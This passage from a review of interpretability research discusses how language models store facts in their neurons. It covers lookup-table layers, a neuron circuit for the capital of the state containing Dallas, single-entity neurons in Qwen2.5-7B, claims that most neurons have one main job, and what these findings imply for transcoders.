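The Google DeepMind team says it mostly failed to reverse-engineer the five layers, and suspects that they contain little more structure to find. In a pure lookup table, the answers follow no rule. An intermediate concept is useful when it applies to many inputs, as "Texas" does for questions about Dallas, Houston and Austin. No such concept connects the names of basketball players. Any intermediate vectors that keep the names distinct will work, and nothing in training favors ones that people can interpret.

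The researchers also trained small networks to map pairs of integers to arbitrary labels. They knew all the data and could generate as much as they liked, but these networks were no easier to interpret and had no sparse structure or meaningful intermediate states. They recommend treating the early feed-forward layers much like the token embedding table, and studying what the resulting vectors represent, for example with SAEs, without expecting to understand how the layers compute them.

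The study covers one model and three sports, and there may be readable steps that it did not find. Other facts are less arbitrary. For example, a surname is a clue to a person's native language, so a model could use a general feature for Polish surnames as well as memorised exceptions.

### The state containing Dallas

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced a task that does have a useful intermediate step. Their method estimates a neuron's contribution to the answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient, which measures how the answer's score changes with that activation. They treat the attention weights and other nonlinear parts as fixed when calculating the gradient.

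The first test of the method was on grammar in Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 neurons were enough to control whether the model preferred a singular or plural verb. Setting these neurons to their average values almost eliminated the preference, while setting all the others to theirs hardly changed it. Circuits made of SAE features were not noticeably smaller. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they compared SAE features with the numbers in the layer's output vector, and a circuit needs about 100 times as many of those numbers as it does neurons inside the layer.

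They then asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were especially meaningful. These formed the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found with a cross-layer transcoder in Claude 3.5 Haiku:

| Group | Neurons | Some of the descriptions |
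|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | The word "capital" in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | The word "state"; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | – |
| Say a capital | 4 | Descriptions that include "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

Arora and colleagues chose a factor between −4 and 4 for each group and multiplied the group's activations by it. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states, as happened in Haiku. This makes the intermediate step more credible, because a transcoder cannot have introduced it here.

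The descriptions also show how a fact can be spread across neurons but still readable. Neither neuron in the Dallas group is described as specific to Dallas, and one responds mainly to Houston. A neuron for Texas places could still help the model identify the state when combined with other information about the city. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense, so the table provides little information about the other 234.

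Another neuron is active on "is" when the text is about state capitals. Changing its activation alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state's name for most of the 50 questions tested. The neuron seems to help the model answer with a capital, rather than storing any particular capital. Like the transcoder graph, the experiment does not show which weights connect Texas with Austin.

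### Single neurons for entities

Some neurons seem to be dedicated to one person or place. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) calls them entity cells, after the "grandmother cell" hypothesis in neuroscience that one brain cell represents one familiar person. An entity cell should respond to its entity in prompts about different facts, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", whereas a knowledge neuron should respond to different wordings of one fact.

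The researchers recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name and standardised it using 399 generic prompts. They then ranked neurons by a stability score:

S = (mean activation)² / (standard deviation across prompts)

The score is higher for neurons that respond strongly and consistently. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top-ranked neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99% of the 200 popular entities tested.

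To test whether these neurons matter, they reversed and amplified each one's activation. They scored recall so that 1 is normal and 0 is the level for an unfamiliar name. Multiplying the Barack Obama neuron's activation by −3 lowered recall of facts about Obama to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 entities, recall dropped substantially and the drop was specific to that entity. The researchers describe these neurons as necessary for recall, but a negative value also pushes the model away from the entity, as in the unlearning experiments by Farrell and colleagues.

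The opposite experiment is more informative. The researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", gave that token the average vector of many entities, and then activated a single neuron. The model's top five predictions included the first token of the right answer for 63.3% of the 109 questions it could answer with the name present. With the average vector alone, or with another entity's neuron, the figure was 1.8%. In the main text, one neuron was enough for 41 of 79 entities, and using several raised this to only 42. In the appendix, which tests all 131 selected entities, one neuron was enough for 74 and several for 75.

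These figures are somewhat optimistic because Yona and colleagues chose the best strength for each entity, from settings up to 200 times the neuron's usual difference from its average. They also used only two prompts per entity to find the neurons. Some of the neurons may respond to a word instead of an entity. For example, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a top neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy. But the neuron for Paris stayed the same when the researchers wrote the city's name in other languages, and most misspellings of "Barack Obama" also led to the same neuron.

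The effect depends strongly on the model. The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B has nearly the same entity cells, but the evidence from interventions was weaker in all six other models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The Google DeepMind results suggest that Pythia 2.8B has no such neuron for Michael Jordan in the five layers studied. If one neuron gave access to all the model's stored information about him, changing that neuron should have affected all nine facts.

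Even in Qwen2.5-7B, an entity cell corresponds to an entity rather than to a single fact about it. Activating the Obama neuron can help the model name his wife, but it also helps with other questions about him. The fact of his marriage may be stored elsewhere, across many neurons. Yona and colleagues therefore describe the cells as access points to distributed knowledge. Similarly, a single neuron could identify Paris while the fact that it is in France is spread across many neurons.

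### Many neurons with related meanings

Shone and Dunlap argue that a fact spread over many neurons can still be readable. They had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact. They describe recall as following several interpretable paths. This would explain why switching off one neuron seldom removes a fact, since the other paths can still lead to the answer.

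They look at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the texts that activate it does not mention John. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron seems to combine two unrelated subjects. They also find that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers.

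The John neuron also shows the limits of this kind of reading, because its value reveals that "John" is the answer but not how the model connects that name with a particular Gospel or password tool. Related neurons would also be active if the model activated general knowledge about a subject alongside the particular fact. To show that these neurons store the fact, researchers would need to show that changing them alters this answer much more than other answers about the same subject.

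### Do most neurons have one main job?

Researchers at Goodfire make the broader claim that most neurons have one main job. Cammarata estimates that this is true of roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that 2–4% are not yet understood. These estimates are preliminary and depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly on stories about other voyages and on steam engines.

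Cammarata attributes much of this variety to the way neurons develop during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters. Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it had two unrelated meanings. Cammarata also finds that neurons in smaller image models cover broader concepts, so a model might have one neuron for cars in general instead of separate neurons for different kinds of car. If language models treat facts the same way, a model with too few neurons would have neurons for French cities rather than for arbitrary mixtures of facts.

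Tigges and colleagues support the claim with tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge model used them to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating activations from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neurons. The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

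These results are good evidence that short descriptions capture much of what neurons do, but weaker evidence that facts are readable. Given the description "baseball players", a judge model can predict when a neuron will be active because the judge has already learned who plays baseball. The description would be accurate, but it would not explain how the neuron detects the players.

Two published objections concern how general the results are. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the required share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with model size in the other three families of ordinary models, by between 1.4 and 6.1 times. In the model that Tigges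 and colleagues tested, the kept share rises from about 8% to 18% if the count includes the network that processes every token, which they had left untouched.

Having many active neurons makes tracing harder, though it does not make each neuron unreadable. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai has yet to test the 90% estimate. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and whether the descriptions still work on unusual inputs, such as nonsense text or prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. Similarly, a description based on common text could miss a neuron's role in recalling a rare fact, such as where a small village lies, even if it predicted the neuron's activity well overall.

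### What each view implies for transcoders

The two views are partly compatible because they concern different parts of the process. Shone and Dunlap mainly read what neurons contribute to an answer, while the Google DeepMind researchers tried to explain how a name leads to that contribution. The baseball neuron fits both accounts because its effect is readable, but the computation that distinguishes baseball players from other athletes mostly is not. There is better evidence that contributions are readable than that the lookup is, and for an arbitrary fact, the lookup contains the knowledge.

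Even if the lookup has no readable steps, a transcoder can still list its results. One feature could respond to "Michael Jordan" and write a vector from which later layers extract "basketball". This would help someone who wants to know what the model recalls about Jordan. But a feature that recognises the whole name in one step, with an activation such as ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1), uses the mechanism that the Google DeepMind tests ruled out for the neurons. A cross-layer transcoder could use one such feature to write to all five layers, hiding the dependence between them. Replacing what layer 2 passes to later layers with its average would expose the difference, because the model's predictions would get worse while the transcoder would predict no change.

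If facts are distributed but readable, neurons are the natural starting point, and researchers need to show that a transcoder adds something to them. It would help most by grouping neurons that work together. Even for the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues started with 257 neurons, and they acknowledge that reasonably complete circuits are still too large for people to interpret easily. A feature that combined neurons for "European capital" and "French" would be easier to use than a list of both, if the layer also uses them together. Researchers could test this by comparing the effect of changing the neurons as a group with the effect of changing the feature.

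Entity cells offer a further test of transcoders. A transcoder for an early layer of Qwen2.5-7B should have a feature that matches the Paris neuron, or a few features that together have the same effect. But transcoders do not always copy such neurons. Yona and colleagues found nearly all their entity cells in Qwen's first few layers, while Shabalin and Piotrowski found almost no neuron features in the first few layers of Gemma 3 4B. If a transcoder spread the Paris neuron over several features, that part of the memory would be harder to read than it is in the neuron itself.
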